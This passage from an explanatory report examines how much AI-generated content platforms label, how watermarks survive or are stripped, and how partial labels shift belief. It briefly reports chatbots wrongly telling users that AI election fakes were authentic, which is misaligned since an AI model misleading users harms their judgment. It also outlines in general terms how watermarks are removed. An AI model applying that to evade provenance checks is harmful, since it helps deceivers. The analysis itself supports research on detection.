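LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognized the output of two of the three companies, which probably explains why both scored 67%. Nobody had tampered with these files. The IPTC recommends that generators put the information in both places, so a platform that reads only one can still find it.

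By September, Instagram was labeling images and videos from both OpenAI and Google. The two tests used different files, so the rise from 14% to 82% is only a rough measure of progress, but labeling had clearly changed. Other platforms still had gaps. TikTok missed both OpenAI files. YouTube had labeled all of OpenAI's content in March, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video the researchers uploaded.

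Most of the unlabeled uploads in the September results were of files that had a machine-readable mark. Of the 17 files, 15 had such a mark when they left the generator. The other two, an image and a video from Luma, had only a visible watermark. The researchers uploaded the original files, but the platforms labeled only 34 of the 52 uploads of marked files, or 65%. They also labeled two of the seven uploads of Luma's files. One of those was on YouTube, which introduced an internal detection system in May 2026 and so may not have needed a mark.

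Videos carried labels about as often as still images did, on 20 of 32 video uploads and 16 of 27 image uploads. At the time of the Haifa case in June 2025, Meta could automatically label only still images, but in September 2026 Meta's Instagram automatically labeled six of the eight AI videos.

Upload tests probably overstate how much synthetic content gets labeled overall. Indicator used generators from three companies that had promised to mark their output, and both teams posted files without editing them or trying to remove the marks. If 40% of synthetic content came from unmarked generators or had lost its marks, and none of that 40% was labeled, a 61% labeling rate for the rest would mean 37% coverage overall.

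The tests also don't measure how quickly labels appear. Rijsbosch and colleagues checked for labels 24 hours after posting, by which time a popular video may already have reached many of its viewers. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025) noted that platforms able to detect AI video don't always flag it to viewers right away.

The September test, however, counted only automatic labels, so it understates how much AI content is labeled. In a larger sample of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that creators had applied 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that Instagram began putting more responsibility on creators to label AI images and videos in December 2026. In August, its disclosure rule had not covered images.

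### Marks that disappear by accident

Marks often disappear without anyone trying to remove them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A video saved with Sora's download button kept its Content Credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

Platforms remove metadata too. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted one Sora video, with its Content Credentials intact, on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

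Almost a year later, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts wherever the platforms allowed it. Most of the original metadata was gone, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checkers detect had generally survived. TikTok consistently added new metadata to files it had labeled so that other platforms could recognize them, but the other platforms largely did not.

A file that has already been on one platform is therefore harder for the next one to recognize. In the four-step example, a synthetic file that goes straight from generator to platform with its mark intact has a 45% chance of getting a label (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8). If half of the synthetic posts on a platform were copies that had lost their marks elsewhere, the share of synthetic posts with a label would fall to about 22%. That share may be lower for popular fakes, because people copy them more often.

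An invisible watermark could make up for a missing label, but only if someone can check for it. In August 2026, after new laws in California and the EU had begun to require public detection tools, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS looked for them from 13 AI providers. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven did not appear to have one. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognized every test image from its own generator.

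### Labels on posts already in circulation

Checking posts already in circulation avoids the artificial conditions of an upload test, but someone has to decide which posts are synthetic. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts through keyword searches. Fifteen keywords, such as "war," "police" and "migrants," related to risks that EU law requires large platforms to manage, and another five, such as "aigenerated," related to AI itself.

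Three of the researchers checked a random subsample of 500 posts for deepfakes, which they defined, following EU guidelines, as realistic generated or manipulated images and videos that would falsely appear authentic. In the 400 posts from the risk keywords, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. Because the sample is so small, the true labeling rate for deepfakes like these could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%.

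Labeling rates were generally much higher for posts found with the AI keywords. A creator who tags a video "madewithai" is not trying to fool anyone, and is probably more willing to add a label and less likely to strip the file's marks. Labels therefore seem to be least common where a missing label is most likely to mislead. A viewer who learns from openly artificial videos that AI content usually has a label will rely too much on labels when judging war footage.

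The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. If they missed ten deepfakes and none had labels, the labeled share would be 26% instead of 33%. But some of the missed fakes may have had labels, since five posts the researchers judged unclear or free of manipulation did carry one.

An earlier study found similar coverage on TikTok and lower coverage on Instagram. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for hashtags such as #trump and #health in Spain, Germany and Poland. On TikTok, about a quarter of the results contained AI imagery, and about half of those disclosed it. The study counted hashtags such as "#ai" as disclosure, though creators sometimes buried them in a long description. On Instagram, 23% of the AI posts had a label, but there were only 13 such posts.

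Platforms now add a larger share of the labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that mass-produced AI videos in August 2025, in which creators had labeled 30% of the posts and TikTok 1%. A year later, TikTok had added most of the labels in their own sample from the platform.

### Music, advertising and text

According to *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026), Deezer reported in 2025 that 44% of the songs uploaded to it were AI-generated, and Tidal recently put its share at more than 43%. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube began labeling such music only in October 2026.

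Houghton describes a leaked report from a major record company and an investigation by the Guardian. They found AI tracks with millions of plays and no label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could have a label on one service and none on another. The leaked report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer said some songs get past its detector after uploaders use tools to remove traces of AI. These examples show that popular AI songs can go unlabeled, but they don't measure what share of AI songs carries a label.

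Some AI content is unlabeled because of platform policy. Spotify says it labels an "AI persona" only if listeners might mistake it for a human. A listener who doesn't know this rule could assume an unlabeled artist is human, when Spotify omitted the label because it considered the artist obviously artificial.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* that Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, scanned 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads and flagged 3,379 as generated or manipulated. Only two of those came with ad text that mentioned AI.

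Resemble benefits commercially from finding a lot of undisclosed AI, and its count depends on its own detector. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files, about 700 of the 3,379 would be false alarms. That wouldn't change the finding that advertisers almost never mention AI in their text. However, the study did not count labels added by Meta, so it can't show that label coverage is close to zero. None of the 971 files Resemble checked had provenance metadata, but platforms often strip it, so the files may have had it originally.

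Ad labels are also changing quickly. In June 2026 Meta began detecting ads made with other companies' AI tools, and in July Google added AI disclosures to ads on Search, YouTube and Discover, according to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Billo.

None of these audits measured labels on text. Copying a paragraph into a post removes any file metadata, so a platform would need a watermark in the words themselves or a detector to identify AI text. Elite Content Marketer's *AI content detection statistics* notes that Claude models launched after 2 August 2026 watermark their text. The research group Epoch AI tested three popular detectors and found that they caught almost all plain AI text but missed up to a fifth of texts that imitated a particular author, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*.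 Even a good detector adds no labels unless a platform runs it on posts and shows readers the result.

### Billions of labels, out of how many?

Companies tend to report how many items they have labeled rather than what share of AI content carries a label. TikTok has labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to Billo, and Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Elite Content Marketer. Google's figure counts invisible watermarks, so it doesn't measure how many viewers saw a label. TikTok's 3 billion labels would cover 75% of the AI-generated items on the platform if there were 4 billion of them, but only 10% if there were 30 billion.

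Estimates of how much content is synthetic vary widely. A study by the software company Kapwing classified 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). That is more than twice the share Stanusch and colleagues found in TikTok search results a year earlier, but the two studies looked at different parts of TikTok and counted different things.

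A rising share of labeled posts doesn't show that labels cover a larger share of AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found more labels on newer posts, which could reflect better detection or more AI content. If labeled posts rose from 5% to 10% of all posts while AI posts rose from 10% to 40%, the share of AI posts with labels would fall from 50% to 25%.

EU law requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the database for labeling decisions, so they could not use it to work out how much synthetic content the platforms identify or label.

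Totals also count every item equally, although people see some items far more often than others. If a platform labels nine synthetic videos with 1,000 views each and misses one with 991,000 views, it has labeled 90% of the videos, but those videos account for less than 1% of the views. Views were also uneven among the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, with a median of 160,000 and an average of 8 million, so how often viewers see a label could depend largely on whether a few popular deepfakes have one.

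### How much coverage do people expect?

We have much less evidence about how much AI content people think is labeled than about how much actually is, and the closest comes from music. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of people who use streaming services did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did. If both figures described the same group, at least 31% of that group would have been wrong.

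These listeners may have trusted labels to alert them, but they may also have thought AI music was rare or never wondered about it. The survey suggests that people underestimate $p$, the share of items that are synthetic, but it doesn't show what they believe about $c$. A mistake about $p$ needs a different correction from a mistake about $c$, because someone who thinks AI music is rare would trust an unlabeled song even on a service with no labels.

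Labeling rates differ between platforms, which makes it hard for people to learn from experience how much AI content is labeled. In March 2026, someone who knew that LinkedIn labeled 67% of Indicator's test posts might have expected about the same from Instagram, where Indicator measured a rate of 14%. If 30% of the items in their Instagram feed were synthetic, they would have put the chance that an unlabeled item was synthetic at about 12%, when the correct figure was 27%.

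## How do open-weight models and removed watermarks change what a missing label means?

Open-weight models and removed watermarks make a missing label less reassuring than the overall share of AI content that is labeled would suggest. Someone who wants a fake to pass as a photograph can choose a generator that adds no watermark or try to remove the one it adds, while someone who makes an AI picture for fun usually has no reason to remove its watermark. Unlabeled synthetic content therefore probably contains a higher proportion of deliberate deception than synthetic content as a whole.

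### Honest and deceptive AI content

Suppose a feed has 2,000 items, of which 600 are synthetic. The makers of 540 of these (90%) are honest, and the makers of the other 60 (10%) want to deceive people. Labels cover 60% of the honest items and 5% of the deceptive ones, which leaves 216 honest and 57 deceptive items without labels. The deceptive share of the unlabeled synthetic items is then

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90\times 0.40}\approx 0.21$$

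or about 21%, compared with 10% of all synthetic items.

On average, 54.5% of the synthetic items in this feed are labeled. A viewer who knows that figure can use Bayes' rule to calculate that about 16% of unlabeled items are synthetic. But if the viewer assumes that labels are equally common on honest and deceptive synthetic content, they will expect 27 deceptive fakes among the unlabeled items when there are 57. A viewer can therefore know the average coverage exactly and still have false assurance about deceptive fakes, which matter most.

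In this feed, an unlabeled item is slightly more likely than the average item to be a deceptive fake. Such fakes make up 3.0% of the whole feed but 3.4% of the unlabeled items, because only three of the 327 labeled items are deceptive. An unlabeled item is also more likely to be real (84%, compared with 70% for the whole feed) and less likely to be an honest AI picture.

The table shows what happens if platforms get better at labeling honest content but still label only 5% of deceptive content.

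| Coverage of honest AI items | Unlabeled items that are synthetic | Unlabeled items that are deceptive fakes | Deceptive fakes a viewer would expect from average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels at all | 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 7% | 3.8% | 0.7% |

As labels cover more of the honest AI content, viewers have good reason to rely on them more, but their estimate of deceptive fakes falls from half the true figure to a fifth of it.

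The assumed 5% may be too pessimistic. In the 2026 audit *Drowning in AI Slop*, a third of the deepfakes on sensitive topics had a platform label. If labels covered 33% of the deceptive items, those items would be about 16% of the unlabeled synthetic content instead of 21%, and an unlabeled item would be less likely to be a deceptive fake than an average item in the feed. This holds whenever labels cover more than about 17% of deceptive items. But not everyone who posted the audited deepfakes meant to deceive, and the auditors probably missed the most convincing ones, so coverage of deliberate deception could be well below a third.

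### Generators that add no mark

Avoiding machine-readable marks took little skill in 2025. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators and found such marks on at least some images from only 19 (38%).

| Kind of system | Systems with a mark |
|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own product, such as ChatGPT | 8 of 10 |
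| An app or website that runs another developer's model and says so | 6 of 15 |
| A model or app on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 2 of 10 |
| An app or website that doesn't disclose its model | 3 of 15 |

Of the 31 systems without a mark, 23 were ordinary websites or phone apps. The others were on Hugging Face, where none of the five most downloaded image models that visitors could try on the site marked its output. One of those five was Stability AI's Stable Diffusion XL. The company's own product, DreamStudio, did add an invisible watermark, so images from its models were marked in some places but not others.

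The researchers may have missed marks that companies didn't disclose, and some services have since added marks, partly because of new laws. But a copy of a model downloaded in 2025 still works as it did then.

Many of the apps relied on models from two developers, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. The researchers argue that if those developers built robust marks into their models, the apps would have to remove a mark to produce unmarked output, rather than simply not add one.

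### Marks inside open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a mark to everything the model produces. When the marking code is separate from the model, someone who has downloaded both can switch that code off. Researchers have therefore tried to build the marking into the model's parameters, so that the model produces marked output without separate code.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, did this for text. At each step, a language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score, and then picks among those with high scores. OpenStamp changes the model's last layer so that some tokens score slightly higher than they otherwise would, and which tokens benefit depends on the context. The developer releases this version and keeps the original private. To check a text of $T$ tokens, the developer compares how likely each token $x_t$ is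 under the two versions, given the tokens before it:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

A high score means the marked version is the more likely source. The method detected at least 99% of marked 200-token passages, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

People who download a model often train it further, which can weaken the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues tested four watermarking methods on Llama-2-7B, an older open-weight model from Meta. They trained each watermarked model to follow instructions, as developers do, and then checked two kinds of output, again with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

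| Marking method | Detected in news text | Detected in answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| KGW Distilled | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 78% | 30% |
| Unremovable | 97% | 71% |
| OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |

All four marks looked fairly durable in news text but were much weaker in answers to instructions, the kind of output people mostly want from a chatbot. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware, another common change, made almost no difference.

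Longer training makes a watermark harder to detect. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a test in which researchers trained the newer LLaMA-3-8B further on math problems. Detection of the paper's own watermark fell to 43% after 300 training steps and 17% after 1,500. Detection of rival watermarks was no higher than 22% and 8% at the same points.

Image models can lose their marks after even less training. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), researchers trained two marked models further on only 50 unmarked pictures. Under the more aggressive settings, their detector read only 70% of the mark's bits correctly for one model and 65% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A mark in the decoder, the component that produces the finished picture, was unaffected because this kind of training doesn't change the decoder. Marking the decoder therefore helps prevent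 accidental loss, but it helps less against someone who controls every component and wants to remove the mark.

Most people who retrain a model presumably want a particular art style or a better math tutor, and may not know that the model had a watermark. So readers can't infer much about a person's intentions from a missing watermark on content they made with an open-weight model. Better watermarking methods also can't help with models that are already in circulation. OpenStamp, for example, doesn't work for a model whose original parameters are public.

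### How much can a watermark withstand?

The best watermarks for images survive almost all everyday edits. *SynthID-Image* reports tests of a version of the watermark that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit, such as filters, rotation and compression. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the marks, compared with 90.62% for the best rival. Google's detector still found 98% after the most severe combinations of edits.

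Other companies' marks may be more fragile. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's new public detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator, according to GDN Online. It recognized all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

These tests cover changes people make for ordinary reasons. Google DeepMind promises less against deliberate attacks. *SynthID-Image* calls perfect security impossible and describes the goal as making the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible.

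There is also a mathematical argument that no watermark can stop every attacker. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which no attacker with realistic computing power can erase without noticeably damaging the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

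- The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original request.
- The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often and that, over many repetitions, can reach a wide range of other good outputs.

Such an attacker can almost always get an unmarked output at least as good as the original, without knowing the secret key or even which watermark the developer used. This works because a detector with few false alarms can flag only a small fraction of all possible good outputs. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the original. For example, a student hiding AI use needs only an unmarked essay that would get the same grade.

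The second assumption is easier to question. Most topics allow many good essays, but a fake photograph of a particular senator in a particular place leaves less room for variation. Still, Zhang and colleagues removed two image watermarks and three text watermarks with little loss of quality, and they expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. Their theorem doesn't establish how much effort an attack on a given system would take, so it is compatible with Google DeepMind's aim of making attacks harder.

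Making watermarks harder to remove can only help with fakes that were watermarked. If 60% of deceptive fakes came from generators that add no watermark, an unremovable watermark that every platform detected and displayed would still identify at most 40% of deceptive fakes.

### AI marks on real photographs

The opposite error is mistaking a genuine photograph for an AI-generated one. Someone could forge an AI mark to discredit an embarrassing picture, or a detector could make a mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

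Classifiers, which look for statistical traces instead of a deliberate mark, also mistake real images for AI-generated ones. In spring 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five classifiers on 15 authentic photographs from the U.S.-Iran war. Two made no errors, but one called six of the photographs AI-generated. Across all five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts were wrong. NewsGuard points out that such errors unfairly discredit people who post real images.

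Forgers would choose which photographs to mark, so forged marks would be as selective as missing ones. Suppose that 20 of the 1,400 real photographs in the earlier feed document wrongdoing, and that forgers get AI labels onto 14 of them. The feed then has 341 labels, of which 96% are correct. Viewers could learn from long experience to trust the labels, and would then dismiss 70% of the photographs that document wrongdoing.

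Viewers who discovered the forgeries might stop believing correct labels too. The wrong labels that Höltervennhoff and colleagues put on human-made images did little harm, but those posts weren't the subject of a public dispute, where one side would have a motive to exploit a false label.

*SynthID-Image* describes two defenses against forgery. One is to make each watermark depend on the picture it marks, which makes it harder to transfer to another. The other is to keep a database of numerical summaries of generated images and accept a watermark as genuine only if the picture also matches an entry. Forgery becomes a bigger concern if a developer releases the watermarking software, because attackers can then study it directly.

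### Checking a suspicious file

Public detectors could help people who don't want to rely on a missing label. Since August 2026, California law has required large AI providers to offer one for free (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). Indicator and WITNESS checked 13 providers that month, and seven seemed to have no detector. Most of the 13 were large companies such as Microsoft, Midjourney and ElevenLabs, so detectors are probably even rarer among smaller services.

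*Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that access has improved since then and that Google's public site will soon work with Apple's models too. But after the summer, the detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each covered only content from that company's own tools, and OpenAI's didn't accept video, according to a guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Someone with a suspicious clip might have to try several sites, and none of them would flag a clip from an unmarked open-weight model.

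A positive result is much more informative than a negative one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's detector on 200 AI images and 200 real ones from posts on X. The detector found a watermark in 36 of the AI images (18%) and none of the real ones. The AI images came from an OpenAI model, but most had no watermark because OpenAI was still introducing it.

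With those rates, a journalist who thought a picture had a 50% chance of being AI-generated could be almost certain after a positive result. After a negative result, the estimate should fall only to 45%, and it should fall even less if the picture could have come from another company's generator.

Many people will ask a chatbot instead, and chatbots can give false assurance directly. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked popular chatbots whether AI-generated election fakes were authentic. Most got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves, and they still failed in a follow-up test after the California law took effect. A viewer told by a chatbot that a fake is authentic has more reason to believe it than one who only sees no label.

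For now, marks and detectors mainly benefit specialists. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that these systems can help fact-checkers, but that the public does not widely understand or use them.

### Where do deceptive fakes come from?

Defenders of marking can reply that it can be worthwhile without stopping determined deceivers. Much synthetic content comes from ordinary users of a few large services, which increasingly mark their output. Google had watermarked 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026), so marking can work at a very large scale.

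In the feed of 2,000 items, labels correctly identify 324 honest AI pictures and cut the synthetic share of the unlabeled items almost in half. This helps anyone who wants to know how a typical picture was made. Zhang and colleagues also see value in weak watermarks, partly because they can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce.

People who make deceptive images also use the large services. In summer 2026, a fake picture of U.S. senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread widely before Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. A platform with the right decoder could have labeled the picture automatically,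 but a decoder can't detect a fake that never had a watermark.

Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven made-up reporters. The Brennan Center got convincing election fakes from every AI tool it tested, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box. Those tests show that a deceiver doesn't need an open-weight model, but they don't measure how often deceivers choose one.

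Known cases can't establish what share of deceptive fakes come from unmarked models, because a mark makes a fake easier to trace. Suppose that 30 of 100 deceptive fakes come from marked services and 70 from unmarked models, and that investigators identify the source of 80% of the marked fakes but only 10% of the others. They would trace 24 fakes to marked services and seven to unmarked models, so marked services would account for 77% of the traced fakes even though they produced only 30% of the total.

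A better estimate would start with fakes that fact-checkers had debunked on other grounds, such as a contradictory photograph or an impossible location, and run each of them through every available detector. The share with a mark would be a minimum estimate of the share made with services that mark their output, since some fakes from those services would have lost their marks.

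## Does partial labeling leave people better or worse at telling real from fake?

Partial labeling probably makes people slightly better, on average, at telling photographs from AI images, but there is no sign that it helps them tell true claims from false ones. It may also make them a little more likely to believe the fakes that platforms fail to label.

### Belief in fakes, belief in real content, and discernment

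Labels can change how much people believe fakes, how much they believe real content, and how well they separate the two. In the German experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, participants who saw no labels gave photographs an average authenticity rating of about 0.63 and AI images about 0.27, a gap of 0.36. With labels on half of the AI images, the estimates imply these ratings:

- Photographs rose to about 0.65.
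- Unlabeled AI images rose to about 0.28, although this change was not statistically significant.
- Labeled AI images fell to about 0.18.

The average for AI images therefore fell to 0.23, and the gap between photographs and AI images grew to 0.42. Participants told the two apart better than before, even though they may have found the unlabeled AI images slightly more convincing.

A short calculation shows how general this is. Let $c$ be coverage, $D$ the drop in belief in a labeled fake, and $S$ the rise in belief in an unlabeled fake. As with fact-check warnings, average belief in fakes changes by $(1-c)\,S - c\,D$. If belief in real content also rises by $S$, the gap between real and fake changes by

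$$S-\big[(1-c)\,S-c\,D\big]=c\,(D+S)$$

which is positive whenever there are any labels at all. So if the spillover is the same for real and fake items, partial labels always widen the gap, even when they increase average belief in fakes. Take 10% coverage, with $D = 0.091$ and $S = 0.019$ from the German experiment. Belief in the average fake rises by 0.008, belief in photographs rises by 0.019, and the gap widens by 0.011. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether believing a fake does more damage than doubting a photograph.

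The spillover can differ between false and true headlines, though. In Study 2 by Pennycook and colleagues, it was 6.4 points for false headlines and 3.6 for true ones. With those figures, the gap between true and false headlines widens only if warnings cover more than about 14% of false headlines. They covered 75% in the experiment, so the overall gap grew from 11 points to 23.

All of this concerns the feed as a whole. Among unlabeled items alone, an equal spillover leaves the gap where it was.

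### How much coverage is enough?

The break-even formula for fact-check warnings also applies to AI labels. Labeling lowers average belief in fakes only if coverage is higher than $c^{*}=S/(D+S)$, where $D$ is the direct effect and $S$ is the spillover. The threshold is lower for AI images than for fact-check warnings because the spillover was smaller relative to the direct effect.

| Experiment | Drop for labeled fakes ($D$) | Rise for unlabeled items ($S$) | Break-even coverage |
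|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 1 (belief) | 0.032 | 0.011 | 26% |
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 2 (sharing) | 13.7 points | 6.4 points | 32% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, AI images only | 0.091 | 0.011 | 11% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues, all unlabeled images | 0.091 | 0.019 | 17% |

Measured coverage is mostly above the image thresholds. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of the deepfakes in their sensitive-topic sample, a rate at which labels would lower the average authenticity rating of AI images by about 0.02. But Instagram labeled only 14% of Indicator's test posts in March 2026, which is between the two thresholds, and coverage of deliberately deceptive content could be lower still. At 5% coverage, labels would raise the average rating by 0.006 with the smaller spillover estimate or 0.014 with the larger one.

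These thresholds are rough. The true spillover for AI images could be zero, in which case any coverage would help. The 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate gives break-even points from about 6% to 25%, before allowing for uncertainty in $D$.

A bigger problem is that the experiments labeled half or three-quarters of the fakes, and $S$ may be smaller when coverage is lower. Suppose that the spillover for images is proportional to coverage. It was 0.019 at 50% coverage, so it would be $0.038c$, and average belief in fakes would change by

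$$c\,\big[0.038\,(1-c)-0.091\big]$$

This is negative at every level of coverage, so there is no break-even point. The same is true with the estimates from both headline studies. On these numbers, low coverage raises average belief in fakes only if people overestimate coverage and so keep trusting unlabeled content after coverage has dropped.

Inattention has the opposite effect. A label can reduce belief in a fake only if the viewer notices it, but the spillover may occur even if viewers have only a general impression that the platform labels AI content. If people scrolling a real feed noticed half as many labels as the German participants did, $D$ would fall to about 0.046. With the same spillover, the break-even point would rise from 17% to 29%, only four points below the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues measured.

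### Doubting real photographs

The calculation so far counts only how often people believe fakes. People also mistake real content for fake, and in one British experiment they did so almost half the time.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed participants an article about protests in California with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, and varied whether a credit or AI label appeared under the picture. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated.

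| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% |

Without a credit or label, people were no more likely to call the AI image synthetic than the real photograph. Some of these answers must have been guesses, because the question had no "unsure" option. Still, people took 47% of real news photographs for fakes, so a modest rise in belief in unlabeled photographs would correct excessive distrust.

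Almost half of the people who saw the labeled AI image later said it was not AI-generated, even though the label was directly under the picture and they spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average.

People who thought they had seen an AI image showed less demand for the outlet's newsletter, which Adena and colleagues interpret as a penalty for apparent AI use. But they couldn't randomly assign that belief, and people who already distrusted the outlet might have been quicker to call its photograph fake. The researchers therefore used the random assignment of pictures and labels to estimate the belief's effect. They found a significant drop in the outlet's perceived quality, but their estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether the belief reduced it. On average, neither the AI image nor the labels changed demand.

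General doubt is especially harmful when fakes are rare. *Echoes of Doubt* notes that people encounter misinformation online less often than is commonly assumed, while public concern about it is relatively high. Of the sensitive-topic posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues checked, 11% were deepfakes. If the other 89% were genuine and people became one percentage point less likely to believe every post, they would reject about eight more genuine posts for each additional deepfake.

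### The liar's dividend

Doubt about real evidence also helps people with something to hide. A politician caught in a genuine scandal can keep some support by calling the evidence fake. This benefit is known as the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. In the scenarios, politicians either suggested that it was hard to know what was real or tried to rally supporters against their opponents.

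*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023), an earlier version of the research, found that both kinds of denial raised support across party lines, and raised it more than apologizing or staying silent did. The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce general trust in the media. Video may not remain an exception, because AI video has become much more realistic since 2023.

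Labels could in principle make such denials harder to believe. Suppose that after hearing a politician's denial, a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that an unlabeled clip is AI-generated. If platforms labeled 90% of AI-generated clips of this kind, the missing label should lower that estimate to 9%. At 33% coverage it should fall only to 40%, and at 5% coverage only to 49%. Labeling at low coverage therefore does little to protect real clips from false denials, and a politician can truthfully point out that many fakes have no label.

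False assurance would help when a politician claims that a real, unlabeled clip is fake. A voter who wrongly believed that labels covered 90% of AI content would dismiss the denial and correctly conclude that the clip was real, but for a bad reason. The same voter would accept an unlabeled fake used to invent a scandal. Schiff and colleagues did not test AI labels, so how labels affect the liar's dividend remains unknown.

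### What happens outside a survey

The experiments on partial labeling lasted a few minutes, and participants had to judge each item. On a real platform, people scroll for entertainment, see labels for months, and seldom have to decide whether anything is authentic. The German experiment also used a different mix of content from real feeds. Half of its images were AI-generated or altered, which could make participants more suspicious than they would be at home. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend matching the share of AI content to real feeds, and members of the team have since used eye tracking to study whether people overlook labels or see them without taking in what they mean.

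One option, described in *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), is to have people browse a mock feed with warnings on some posts and record what they click, like and share. This captures some inattention but not months of experience. On live platforms, outside researchers can mostly just post, reply, send messages or buy advertisements. They can't hide labels from a random half of users, as a clean test would require.

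In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied a large video platform before and after it introduced a disclosure policy, comparing categories with a lot of AI content to categories with little. Plays and likes of AI videos generally fell, but labeled AI videos got more engagement than unlabeled ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that disclosure reduces distrust. If so, viewers had become wary of unlabeled AI videos, which is the opposite of false assurance. But creators who disclose AI use may also make better videos or have more loyal followers. The findings are preliminary, and likes don't show whether viewers think a video is real, since people can enjoy an obviously artificial video or avoid a convincing one.

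In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) also studied engagement, using TikTok posts from before and after the platform required disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite it among studies reporting that labels can reduce engagement, and note that this could discourage creators from disclosing. A smaller share of AI content would then be labeled over time, which a single-session experiment cannot detect.

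The best field evidence on doubt comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily. In early 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers took one of two short picture quizzes. One asked which image in each of three pairs was AI-generated, and the other asked where the pictures had been taken.

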